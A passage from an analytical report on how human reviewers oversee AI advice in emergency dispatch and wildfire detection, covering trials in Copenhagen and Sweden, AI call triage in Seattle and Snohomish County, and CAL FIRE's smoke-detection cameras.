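| Change | Average wait for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes |
| 10 seconds per case to record a first judgement | 5 minutes |
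| 20 seconds per case to write a reason | 8 minutes |
| Second reviewer for one case in ten | 6 minutes |
| Second reviewer for every case | No average: the queue keeps growing |

Adding 20 seconds to a three-minute task nearly doubles the wait. The county would have time for the first judgement in most storms but should drop written reasons when the queue is long. It should use second reviewers only for the few cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a decision to recall a crew.

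Real dispatchers have even less time. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers said that a heavy workload and a rule to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds made them cut calls short and ask colleagues and the on-call doctor for advice less often. An earlier study at the Oslo centre found that when dispatchers failed to identify a stroke, the median assessment lasted 55 seconds. A remedy that adds 20 seconds would lengthen such an assessment by more than a third. The extra time might be well spent on asking another question, but it would do little good if it went to filling in a form.

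### What happens to reviewers' skill?

If the AI handles all the easy cases, reviewers get less practice. The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the drop.

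No similar study of dispatchers or damage analysts seems to exist, but there are reasons to expect them to lose skill too. New reviewers learn from easy cases what a harmless report sounds like, which helps them notice an odd one. In the study by Dratsch and co-authors, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. A county that stops producing experienced reviewers may catch fewer errors in ten years, even if its override rate looks normal today.

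Hard cases alone are a poor substitute, partly because reviewers often don't learn how those cases ended. The dispatchers in the stroke study said their workload left little time for debriefings. Without feedback, reviewers can repeat the same mistake for years while growing more confident.

On quiet days, the county can have reviewers practice on routine reports without AI labels. If 20 real cases arrive in an hour, adding four practice reports would raise the average wait from one minute to a little under two, and reviewers could set the practice reports aside whenever a real case came in. Afterwards, they should see the AI's label and, if somebody followed up, what had happened at the house. Reports from the random audits would work well because the county has to check them anyway.

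Staff also need to practise working without the AI, since a storm can cut the connection to the model. The county would then have 150 reports an hour and two people who can review 40. A drill would show whether they can still pick out the most urgent reports quickly, and how many extra people the county would have to call in.

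## What have emergency call centres found?

Emergency call centres publish little about how often their staff correct an AI. The closest evidence comes from two randomised trials, in Copenhagen and central Sweden, that measured how dispatchers responded to an AI's advice on live calls. Seattle and Snohomish County, both in Washington State, use AI on calls every day but have published call counts and hardly any results for callers.

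### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI alerts help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. About 70% of its dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics.

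During each call, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, random assignment determined whether the system showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it and recorded only the time. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately. They could not tell when the system had suppressed an alert.

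| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Received during the trial | 226,130 |
| Processed by the model | 169,049 |
| Flagged as a suspected cardiac arrest | 5,847 |
| Randomly assigned | 5,242 |
| Confirmed arrests in the final analysis | 654 |

The model missed a quarter of the calls because its servers were too small and kept going down. The large drop at the end of the table comes mostly from false alerts. Of the 5,242 calls, 4,283 matched no cardiac arrest in the Danish registry, so the researchers left them out. They also left out repeat calls about the same patient, calls from police, and arrests in which someone had started CPR before ringing.

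| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant; for recognition, the p-value was 0.15. The counts are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The trial therefore found no clear benefit but did not rule out a moderate one.

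The model was more sensitive than the dispatchers, so this result needs explaining. Across all the calls it processed, including those outside the randomised comparison, its accuracy compared with theirs as follows:

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

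One explanation is that the model mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of those in the trial's comparison group, where the model had raised an alert that they couldn't see. Acting on every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points, less than the 10-point difference that the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect.

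False alerts probably contributed too. The model correctly left 97.4% of ordinary calls alone, but only 0.7% of all calls were cardiac arrests. The other 2.6% of ordinary calls therefore produced more than 4,000 false alerts, compared with fewer than 1,000 correct ones. Among the alerts assigned to be shown to dispatchers, 82% were false. Dispatchers had good reason to doubt each alert, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not explain why it had raised them.

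The timing supports this explanation. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the model raised its alert. Those who saw the alert took 20 seconds, and those who didn't took 22. Dispatchers seem to have kept asking questions until they were satisfied, regardless of the alert. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and should have received more training beforehand.

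If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, raising the number of ambulances driving with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised, more than the 20 wasted trips that the invented county accepts to avoid one miss. A service could reasonably accept a higher ratio for cardiac arrest, where a few minutes without CPR can be fatal. Dispatchers had already sent a full response to almost two-thirds of the false alerts, presumably because the callers described something serious. The extra burden would have been much greater if the false alerts had all come from trivial calls.

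An alert that prompted one more question about the patient's breathing would take fewer resources than one that prompted an immediate dispatch, but the trial didn't test this. It also analysed only calls where the model raised an alert, so it can't show whether dispatchers were less watchful when the model raised none, as happened in 15% of arrests. And since every dispatcher saw alerts on some calls, they may have learned from these and done better on calls where no alert was shown, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were.

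### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish trial instead covered how dispatchers choose between patients when two or more are waiting and only one ambulance is free. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could help dispatchers send the ambulance to the sickest patient. The trial ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, and in neighbouring Västmanland for the last six months.

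Uppsala's nurses sort ambulance requests into four levels. According to *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019), ambulances use lights and sirens for 1A and 1B calls, 2A calls are urgent but not emergencies, and the centre may delay 2B calls to keep ambulances available. The trial included only adults at levels 2A and 2B, which limited the harm that bad advice could do.

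When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. The software then randomly chose whether to mark the patient with the highest risk score or to keep the scores hidden. The score combined the chances of four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. The first outcome counted for half the score. The mark was red if the model was confident and orange if it was less confident. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls, and could choose a different patient.

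The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, which hospitals calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate. Ties also counted as correct, so a random choice would have been right more than half the time.

| Who chose the patient | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% |
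| Dispatchers without the AI's advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the AI's advice | 68.3% |
| The AI, if dispatchers had always followed it | 72.2% |

Giving dispatchers advice is likely to have a benefit, but its size is uncertain. The comparison between dispatchers with and without advice rests on 1,245 situations and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues filled in missing vital signs with a partly random method, and they warn that a different random seed can make the result non-significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the results could go into a doctoral thesis.

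Dispatchers also seem to have wanted the advice. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher compared the same patients again before anyone sent an ambulance. The software had hidden the scores the first time in 200 of these, which suggests that some dispatchers repeated the comparison hoping to see them.

The trial measured how often dispatchers overrode the AI on live calls, which is rare in this field. Dispatchers who saw the AI's advice chose a different patient in 19.1% of situations. When the scores were hidden, their choice differed from the AI's 46% of the time, so the advice clearly influenced them.

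On average, the overrides made the choices worse. Dispatchers overrode the AI in about 126 of the 660 situations in which they saw its advice. If they had followed it every time, about 26 more of their choices would have been correct. The researchers calculated this after the trial, and an early warning score leaves out some good reasons to override, such as pain. A dispatcher who sent the ambulance to a patient with a broken hip and a normal pulse could have been right.

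The confidence colours were informative, but dispatchers didn't use them. The AI's choice was correct in 78.5% of situations with a red mark and 67.4% of those with an orange one, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often, in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones. If the AI had decided every red case and the dispatchers every orange one, 71.8% of the choices would have been correct, nearly as many as if the AI had decided everything. Most of the accuracy lost to overrides therefore came from the red cases, where the model was confident. In the orange cases, the dispatchers' judgement made little difference to accuracy. A service that wanted to save staff time could accept the confident recommendations without review and have people check the others, at least for patients at this level of urgency.

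The advice may also have saved time. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse this, so the finding needs confirmation, but saving that much time would matter in a control room with a single ambulance dispatcher on duty.

Advice changed dispatchers' decisions in Sweden but not in Copenhagen. Spangler and colleagues attribute the Copenhagen result to dispatchers' failure to follow the alerts and call for research on building trust. Trust may be part of the answer, but the tasks were also very different. Swedish dispatchers requested the advice at the moment they had to choose, while the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. In Sweden, the ambulance was going to somebody in any case, so bad advice sent it to the wrong patient but never caused an unnecessary trip. Swedish dispatchers working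 without advice were also only about 7 points better than chance, which left far more room for improvement than in Copenhagen.

No newer randomised trial of AI advice to dispatchers seems to have appeared. In the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, only one of five studies on dispatch support was a randomised trial. Three tested models on old records, and one compared a language model's answers with those of experts in invented scenarios. Neither the Danish nor the Swedish trial tested whether more patients survived.

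### Nurse-line prompts in Seattle

Michael Sayre, who co-authored the Copenhagen trial, is also the medical director of the Seattle Fire Department. The department works with Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen model. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, made the department's use of AI on live calls widely known.

The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only on calls that had ended. Its staff can review only a small percentage of medical calls, while the AI can check many more to see whether dispatchers asked the right questions. In December 2023, the department began using it during calls as well.

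The live prompts suggest transferring callers to a nurse line that Seattle opened in February 2022 for people with minor medical problems. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins expected dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls to it a year, according to the Seattle Fire Department (2022). The nurses work at a call centre in Texas for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, book a car to a clinic or order an ambulance. Corti's AI processes every 911 medical call and displays a message on the dispatcher's screen if the call seems suitable for the nurse line. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller, and the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt.

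This system is an adviser in the report's terms, but its prompts only recommend a slower response. A wrong prompt can therefore lead to a miss, where a seriously ill caller goes to a nurse instead of getting an ambulance. The dispatcher is the first safeguard against this and the nurse is the second.

In a 2024 news release from Corti, Sayre credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. Beekman reports that a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. The number of transfers doesn't show whether the additional callers all had minor complaints, such as sore throats, and no longer tie up an ambulance, or whether they included someone with an early heart attack. Some of the rise may also have come from dispatchers getting used to the nurse line, which was less than two years old when the prompts began.

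The department had introduced the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that dispatchers had not become more consistent. He nevertheless said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The rise in transfers suggests that prompts influence dispatchers, but to validate them for sicker patients, the department would need to know whether the prompts pick out the right callers.

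The department had no such figures to share when Beekman published the investigation in June 2026. The most useful would be the share of prompts that dispatchers reject and the share of transferred callers who turn out to need an emergency ambulance. The department could calculate the second share separately for transfers made with and without a prompt. If it were higher with a prompt, the AI would be steering the wrong people to the nurse line.

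The city would also need AMR's records to find out what happened to a caller after a wrong prompt. Ambulances that AMR sends to 911 callers normally have to arrive within a set time. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that in 2022 the department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from these limits and stopped tracking them. Scoggins told the City Council that such calls are "now out of our system".

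The department says that it has been cautious and that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. Corti adds that the increase in transfers followed the department's protocols. The company is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Scoggins told the council that the city has a limited number of crews and that the nurse line helps keep them free. These points are reasonable, and dispatchers aren't penalised for ignoring prompts, which removes one pressure to agree. But they may still miss wrong prompts even though they are free to reject them. The Swedish dispatchers were also free to disagree, and they followed orange advice almost as often as red.

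**The death of Pamela Hogan** happened before the AI's live prompts began in December 2023, though it often comes up in discussions of the AI. Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times. She never received care and died, according to a lawsuit her estate brought against the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the consequences of the AI's use, even though the prompts came later. The case is still relevant to the nurse line because it shows how long a caller can wait after a mistaken transfer.

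At a council committee meeting in September 2026, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme, but gave no details. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Councilmember Rob Saka insisted that humans stay in the loop "end to end". Committee chair Bob Kettle wanted the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that nurses order. AMR would have to agree to this, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

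In November, the Seattle Times reported on a 2019 memo in which a city technology officer warned the department about bias. The officer wrote that AI might treat callers differently because of their accent, disability or race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the officer recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but that the department apparently did little about them. Experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation. Such an evaluation could test the officer's concern by comparing how often wrong prompts appear for callers with and without a strong accent.

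The city has meanwhile examined a different Corti product much more carefully. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot, due to run for at least six months from August, in which an app takes notes while paramedics talk to a patient. Paramedics tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. The paramedic corrects the transcript, a language model extracts the medical details, and the paramedic checks those details before copying them into the record. When the live prompts began, 911 callers were not told about them and could not refuse them, although a wrong prompt can delay an ambulance.

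### The non-emergency line in Snohomish County

Snohomish County 911, just north of Seattle, uses the AI front line arrangement. Ava, a voice assistant from the company Aurelian, answers the non-emergency number and transfers possible emergencies to staff. Aurelian co-founder Max Keenan argues that centres waste highly trained people on minor complaints. He says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* that non-emergency callers around the country can wait up to 40 minutes for an answer.

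Ava handled a surge of roughly 2,500 calls in the first 48 hours of a storm, FOX 13 Seattle reports. It flagged 149 of them, about 6%, as possible emergencies and transferred them to staff. It also sent automated texts to 400 callers. Staff received about three flagged calls an hour, and about 49 an hour stayed with the AI.

This is one of the few published figures for how often an AI hands emergency calls to a person during a disaster. It doesn't show whether Ava transferred the right calls, because the agency hasn't published how many of the 149 transfers were needless or how many of the other 2,351 calls were emergencies. If 1% of the calls that stayed with Ava were emergencies, it missed about 24. It would then have transferred 86% of all emergencies if all 149 transferred calls were emergencies, or 68% if only 50 were.

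A random audit of the calls that Ava kept could narrow this down, but it would have to be large. Even if an audit of 300 recordings found no emergencies, Ava could still have missed up to about 24 during the storm.

**The yearly counts** come from Snohomish County 911's *2025 Annual Report*:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 536,482 | 489,604 | 484,642 |
| Non-emergency calls | 206,118 | 191,839 | 74,540 |
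| Calls listed under "Aurelian AI" | None | 10,960 | 87,553 |
| 911 calls answered within 20 seconds | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

The AI's calls can't all be a subset of the non-emergency calls, because the AI's total was higher in 2025. If the two rows don't overlap, the AI took 54% of that year's combined 162,093 calls. The agency doesn't specify where it counts a call that Ava hands to staff, so some calls may appear twice. At the storm's rate of 6%, this would affect about 5,300 calls a year, too few to change the AI's share much. The overlap would be larger if Ava also transfers many calls for other reasons, such as a caller asking for a person.

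Calls in the non-emergency row fell by 117,299 between 2024 and 2025, but calls in the AI's row rose by only 76,593, so the combined total fell by about 40,700. Some people may have called less often, the agency may have changed how it counts, or callers who used to give up and ring again may now get through the first time. A much more worrying possibility is that some people hang up when they hear a machine and never report their problem. Few of them seem to have called 911 instead, since emergency calls also fell slightly.

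The agency's director of operations and other leaders present the AI, Ava, as a way to keep emergency lines clear at busy times. It is unclear from the answering times whether it does so. The share of 911 calls answered within 20 seconds rose by two percentage points in 2024, when Ava took fewer than 11,000 calls, and barely changed in 2025, when Ava took eight times as many. Ava may still have freed staff for other work, or prevented delays during storms that would not show up in a yearly average.

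The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* gives Ava's total as more than 220,000 calls, over twice the 98,513 that the agency counted up to the end of 2025. Calls from 2026 could explain part of the gap. Explaining all of it would require more than 121,000 calls in 2026, well above the total for the whole of 2025, so the two figures may count different things.

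In March 2026, Snohomish County 911 received accreditation for its medical dispatching, which requires it to review randomly selected calls and keep dispatchers' critical deviations from protocol to no more than 3%. It could produce the missing error figures for Ava in a similar way, by having its reviewers score a random sample of Ava's calls and publishing the result. Beekman reports that the agency also uses a separate AI assistant on emergency calls. That tool would need its own audit because it advises a person who is already on the line.

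### Language models and synthetic calls

Researchers presented two early studies of AI for call centres at the 2026 meeting of ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crises. Neither involved live callers, so they provide more evidence about models than about emergency services.

In *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers*, Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler (2026) had the language models GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort emergency call transcripts by urgency. The models used the ABCDE scheme, in which medical staff check a patient's airway, breathing, circulation, neurological state (disability) and whole body (exposure), in that order. Both performed well with only brief instructions, and well-designed guidelines improved their results significantly. A centre could therefore adapt a model to local rules by rewriting its instructions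 instead of training a new one. It would need to retest the model after each change, because an instruction that helps with chest pain could make the model worse at recognising a stroke.

Sorting a transcript is easier than handling a call, because the transcript already contains the answers to the questions the call taker thought to ask. If nobody asked whether the patient was breathing, even a perfect classifier lacks that information. Franke and colleagues see promise in the models but urge centres to consider carefully whether the risks are justified.

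The second study, *Designing a Human-in-the-Loop AI System* (Dursunoğlu, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), describes software for handling a surge of emergency calls. The software transcribes calls, estimates how severe each one is, and groups reports that are close together on the map and similar in content. Operators see the groups and make the decisions. The system does much more than the duplicate-crash tool in New Orleans, which handles one known incident at a time. The researchers tested it on synthetic calls in a simulated surge and report promising classification and well-calibrated confidence scores. They call these results preliminary and have yet to compare the system with simpler methods or test it with operators and in the field.

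Synthetic calls do have advantages. Researchers know the correct label for every call, including those the AI labels as harmless, so they can count misses that a live service would never discover. They can simulate an earthquake repeatedly without putting anyone at risk. They can also change one detail at a time, such as the caller's accent, and see whether the label changes.

Synthetic call sets can't easily reproduce the mix of calls that a centre receives. The Copenhagen model recognised 85% of cardiac arrests and correctly raised no alert for 97.4% of other calls. With the same accuracy on a synthetic set where half of the calls are cardiac arrests, 97% of its alerts would be correct. In Copenhagen, where fewer than one call in a hundred was an arrest, only 18% were correct. For the same reason, confidence scores that are well calibrated on the synthetic set can be far too high on real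 calls.

Invented callers may also be too clear, whereas real callers sometimes shout over sirens, leave out the most important fact or hand the phone to a child. If the people or programs that write the calls use the same list of symptoms as the people who label them, the model mainly has to recognise that list.

Before a centre shows an AI's labels to its staff, it can run the model silently on real calls, much as the Copenhagen software did when it suppressed alerts. Dispatchers would work as usual while the centre compared the labels with what crews found. The centre would learn the model's false alert rate on real calls and, for patients who reached a hospital or a registry, which cases it missed. If researchers in Copenhagen had done this before designing their trial, which looked for a ten-point gain, they would also have learned that dispatchers already recognised about nine in ten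 of the arrests the model flagged.

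## What have users of fire cameras, damage images and crisis messages found?

CAL FIRE, California's state fire service, receives smoke alerts from AI that monitors more than 1,300 cameras, and its staff check the images before they send a crew. This kind of gate suits cameras better than it would suit emergency calls, because staff can look at the hillside again a minute later or from another mountain. CAL FIRE publishes how many fires the cameras find, but counts of the alerts its staff reject are much harder to find.

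### From the camera to the crew

The University of California San Diego runs the cameras in a programme called ALERTCalifornia. Each camera turns full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photos per turn, according to Rogers's *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*. Software from DigitalPath, a company in Chico, searches the photos for smoke. CAL FIRE began using the software in six command centres in the summer of 2023 and had it in all 21 by September.

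The Qualcomm Institute's *AI Fire-Detection Tool Honored with "Innovations in Networking" Award by CENIC* and KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires* describe what happens to an alert:

1. The software draws a red box around the possible smoke, estimates its location and adds a percentage for its certainty.
2. A dispatch centre and an intelligence centre receive the alert.
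3. Staff look for the smoke on other cameras and for heat on satellite images, and may ask a crew on the ground.
4. If they decide that it is a fire, firefighters respond.

Just before 3 a.m. one night in August 2023, an alert woke Scott Slumpff, a CAL FIRE battalion chief. Crews put out the fire on Mount Laguna in San Diego County before it grew larger than 10 feet by 10 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023). The response to what appears to be the same fire included about 60 firefighters, seven engines and two bulldozers, Trotta reports in *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires*.

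In the Tools and Weapons episode *Everybody Goes Home*, Kern County deputy fire chief Zachary Wells says the county has 47 fire stations with one engine each, and about 170 firefighters on duty for 8,141 square miles. If the county answered a false alarm with a response like the one on Mount Laguna, it would tie up 15% of those engines and more than a third of the firefighters.

ALERTCalifornia's *When the AI Sees Smoke*, a guide for software developers, describes a screen on which operators check detections from an AI system called CONDOR. It is unclear how CONDOR relates to the DigitalPath software. The screen opens on the newest image. The operator can replay the last 25 images in about eight seconds, magnify part of the picture threefold and turn the camera itself towards the smoke. The replay is probably the most useful tool, because fog and smoke can look alike in one image but drift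 differently.

The platform checks CONDOR for new detections once a minute, according to ALERTCalifornia's *Condor AI Detection*. If a camera takes two minutes to turn, smoke could be visible for about three minutes, plus image-processing time, before an operator gets the alert.

Operators can switch off a type of detection, such as detection in video clips. If a camera has detected smoke only in a clip, that operator's device then shows no alert for it anywhere. The setting reduces clutter, but a supervisor should know who is using it, especially when one person is on duty alone.

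The guide lists no button for rejecting an alert. The live record of a detection expires three hours after the activity stops, but a second database keeps the detection. Nobody can later tell a rejected alert from an unopened one unless staff note their decisions elsewhere.

### When the supplier checks first

Pano AI, a San Francisco company, sells fire detection to utilities and fire agencies. Its camera stations produce a full panorama every minute, and its own analysts review every detection, according to the company's *Early wildfire detection and intelligence for rapid response*. The analysts then send each confirmed incident to all the responding agencies at once, by email or text message.

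Pineda and Peterson (2026) describe one such alert in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*. In March 2026, the AI detected what looked like smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the state's forest service and Arizona Public Service, the utility that had the camera installed. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres.

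Pano's fee of around $50,000 a year per camera includes this checking by analysts. At that price, the 71 cameras that Arizona Public Service planned to have by the end of the summer would cost about $3.6 million a year.

The analysts filter out most false alarms before they reach the fire agencies, but they also withhold the information an agency would need to calculate an override rate. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a real fire, the agency may not learn of it until someone calls 911. Remote analysts may also lack knowledge that a local dispatcher might have, such as that a rancher has a permit to burn brush that day.

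EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, tried Pano's system with utilities and fire agencies in 2021. EPRI (2021) reported a false positive rate of 0.37%, and its examples of false notifications include industrial smoke and prescribed burns. The rate is ambiguous without its denominator. It would mean one false alarm in 270 if it is a share of notifications, but about five a day from every station if it is a share of panoramas. Pano validated incidents before it issued alerts, so a rate based on notifications would measure the AI and the analysts together.

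Estimates of the time gained also differ. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service told Pineda and Peterson that the alerts come about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average. The utility's forestry director told Scientific American that they sometimes beat callers by 10 to 25 minutes. In EPRI's example, the Round Fire, the lead was one minute. An average lead is meaningful only if it includes the fires that callers reported first, counted as negative leads.

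### Too many alerts at PG&E

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility in northern and central California, sent alerts from AI suppliers to its own analysts. PG&E's *EPIC 3.45 Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* (2024) reports on a trial of three suppliers, using up to 160 of the company's 600 or so cameras. By the last phase, PG&E wanted a supplier to

- detect 95% of daytime fires within five minutes of smoke entering the picture,
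- locate 85% of fires to within a mile, and
- keep redundant alerts, meaning alerts about fires that the analysts already knew of, to 10%.

The suppliers' systems found fires reliably, but they weren't consistently faster than the analysts' existing methods and often placed fires too far from their true position. Repeated emails about known fires, mixed with new alerts, created so much "noise" that analysts couldn't tell which emails to open first. PG&E selected none of the three suppliers, but later reported much better results from a fourth.

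PG&E names controlled burns as the main source of redundant alerts. The AI is right to label a controlled burn "smoke", so an analyst who closes the alert isn't overriding that label, but the alert still takes as much attention as a false one. A service should therefore record "no smoke", "known fire" and "no action needed" separately. PG&E's nine performance targets included a limit on redundant alerts but none on false ones, although the project also aimed for a low false positive rate.

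Insignificant alerts had already slowed the analysts down in an earlier trial with only 46 cameras, so PG&E limited this one to 160. The limit made it harder to locate fires, because some were in view of only one camera. Two cameras can fix a fire's position by triangulation, but with one camera the software must estimate the distance from a single picture, and it places the fire too far away if it draws its box around smoke high in the sky. Better filtering of repeated alerts would have let PG&E add cameras and so locate fires more accurately.

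| | Who checks first | Who spends time on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CAL FIRE | Its dispatch and intelligence staff | CAL FIRE |
| Pano AI | Pano's analysts | Pano, and every agency alerted if one gets through |
| PG&E's trial | PG&E's analysts | PG&E |

### How many of California's alerts were false?

Brian York, CAL FIRE's deputy chief for fire intelligence, gave Rogers these figures for 2024:

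| | Fires | Share of all fires |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfires in CAL FIRE's area | 7,553 | 100% |
| Picked up by the cameras | 1,668 | 22% |
| Picked up before any 911 call | 636 | 8% |

All three rows count fires. CAL FIRE would have to add the number of alerts to calculate a false alarm rate, and the number of alerts its staff checked and rejected to calculate an override rate. Up to 83% of alerts could have been wildfires if the AI sent 2,000 separate alerts that year, but fewer than 5% were if it sent 36,500.

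The larger number is plausible. Caulfield's *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*, an article on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, says DigitalPath's system reduced about 8 million images a day to about 100 alerts a day in 2023, or about 36,500 a year. The article also gives a range of 50 to 300 events a day, which would make the 1,668 fires between 1.5% and 9% of the year's events.

These percentages are rough because DigitalPath also watched cameras outside California and its software has changed since 2023. Many of the other alerts may also have correctly detected controlled burns or fires outside CAL FIRE's area. Even so, reviewers may well set aside most of the alerts they see. They probably have time to do this, because 100 alerts a day is about five for each of the 21 command centres, although a lightning storm could bring far more at once.

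Some of the 5,885 fires that the cameras didn't pick up weren't the AI's mistakes either. Cameras can't see through mountains or into the bottom of a canyon, and people in cities use their phones to report a fire almost as soon as it starts.

The closest available figure to a false alarm rate comes from the AI's first two months of use in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that the AI alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and that CAL FIRE confirmed 77 of them (60%) as fires. The other 51 could include clouds, legal burns and fires that went out before anyone arrived. If staff had already screened the 128 incidents, the AI's raw alerts were wrong more often than these figures indicate.

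According to Kauffman's *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection*, CAL FIRE said in 2023 that AI had detected 40% of fires before a 911 call. In 2024, the cameras detected only 8% of all fires before callers reported them, which was 38% of the fires the cameras detected. The 40% is probably also a share of the fires the cameras detected.

**Newer totals** also count only fires. CAL FIRE's 2026 web page *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* reports that the cameras have alerted the agency to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before a 911 call. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection*, says that about 3,600 detections came within 12 months, which would be more than twice the 2024 figure. If 3,600 is instead the total since 2023, at least 60% of the fires detected in years other than 2024 were detected before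 a call. On either reading, the cameras are detecting fires before a 911 call more often than they did in 2024.

According to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026), AI on the ALERTWest platform reported more than 900 new fires in California before the public did in 2025. If CAL FIRE's 3,600 covers a single year, the portion of those fires found before a call would be at least twice the Axios figure, so the two totals must differ in the cameras, dates or events they include. Neither total comes with the number of rejected alerts or the time a check took.

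### What do reviewers teach the detector?

Trotta reports that Suzann Leininger, a CAL FIRE intelligence specialist, reviewed recordings of what the AI had identified as fires and told it "yes" or "no". Hundreds of specialists did the same. Neal Driscoll, the professor who founded ALERTCalifornia, said the AI improved within weeks. That same year, CAL FIRE's Marcus Hernandez told Kauffman that it still needed help at night and with clouds and smudges.

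These answers teach the AI about its false alarms but not about smoke it missed. To find missed smoke, CAL FIRE staff could take the fires that callers reported first, replay the camera images from the minutes before each call, and mark any visible smoke. Few other emergency services have such a good way to find their misses. A call centre's recordings, for example, don't include what callers would have said if they had been asked another question.

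Training to prevent false alarms can also make the software miss fires. Rogers reports that developers had to train it not to report steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal fields in Sonoma County. If it learned to ignore anything pale that rises from those hills, it might ignore smoke there too. Running the software on old images of fires from the same cameras would test this.

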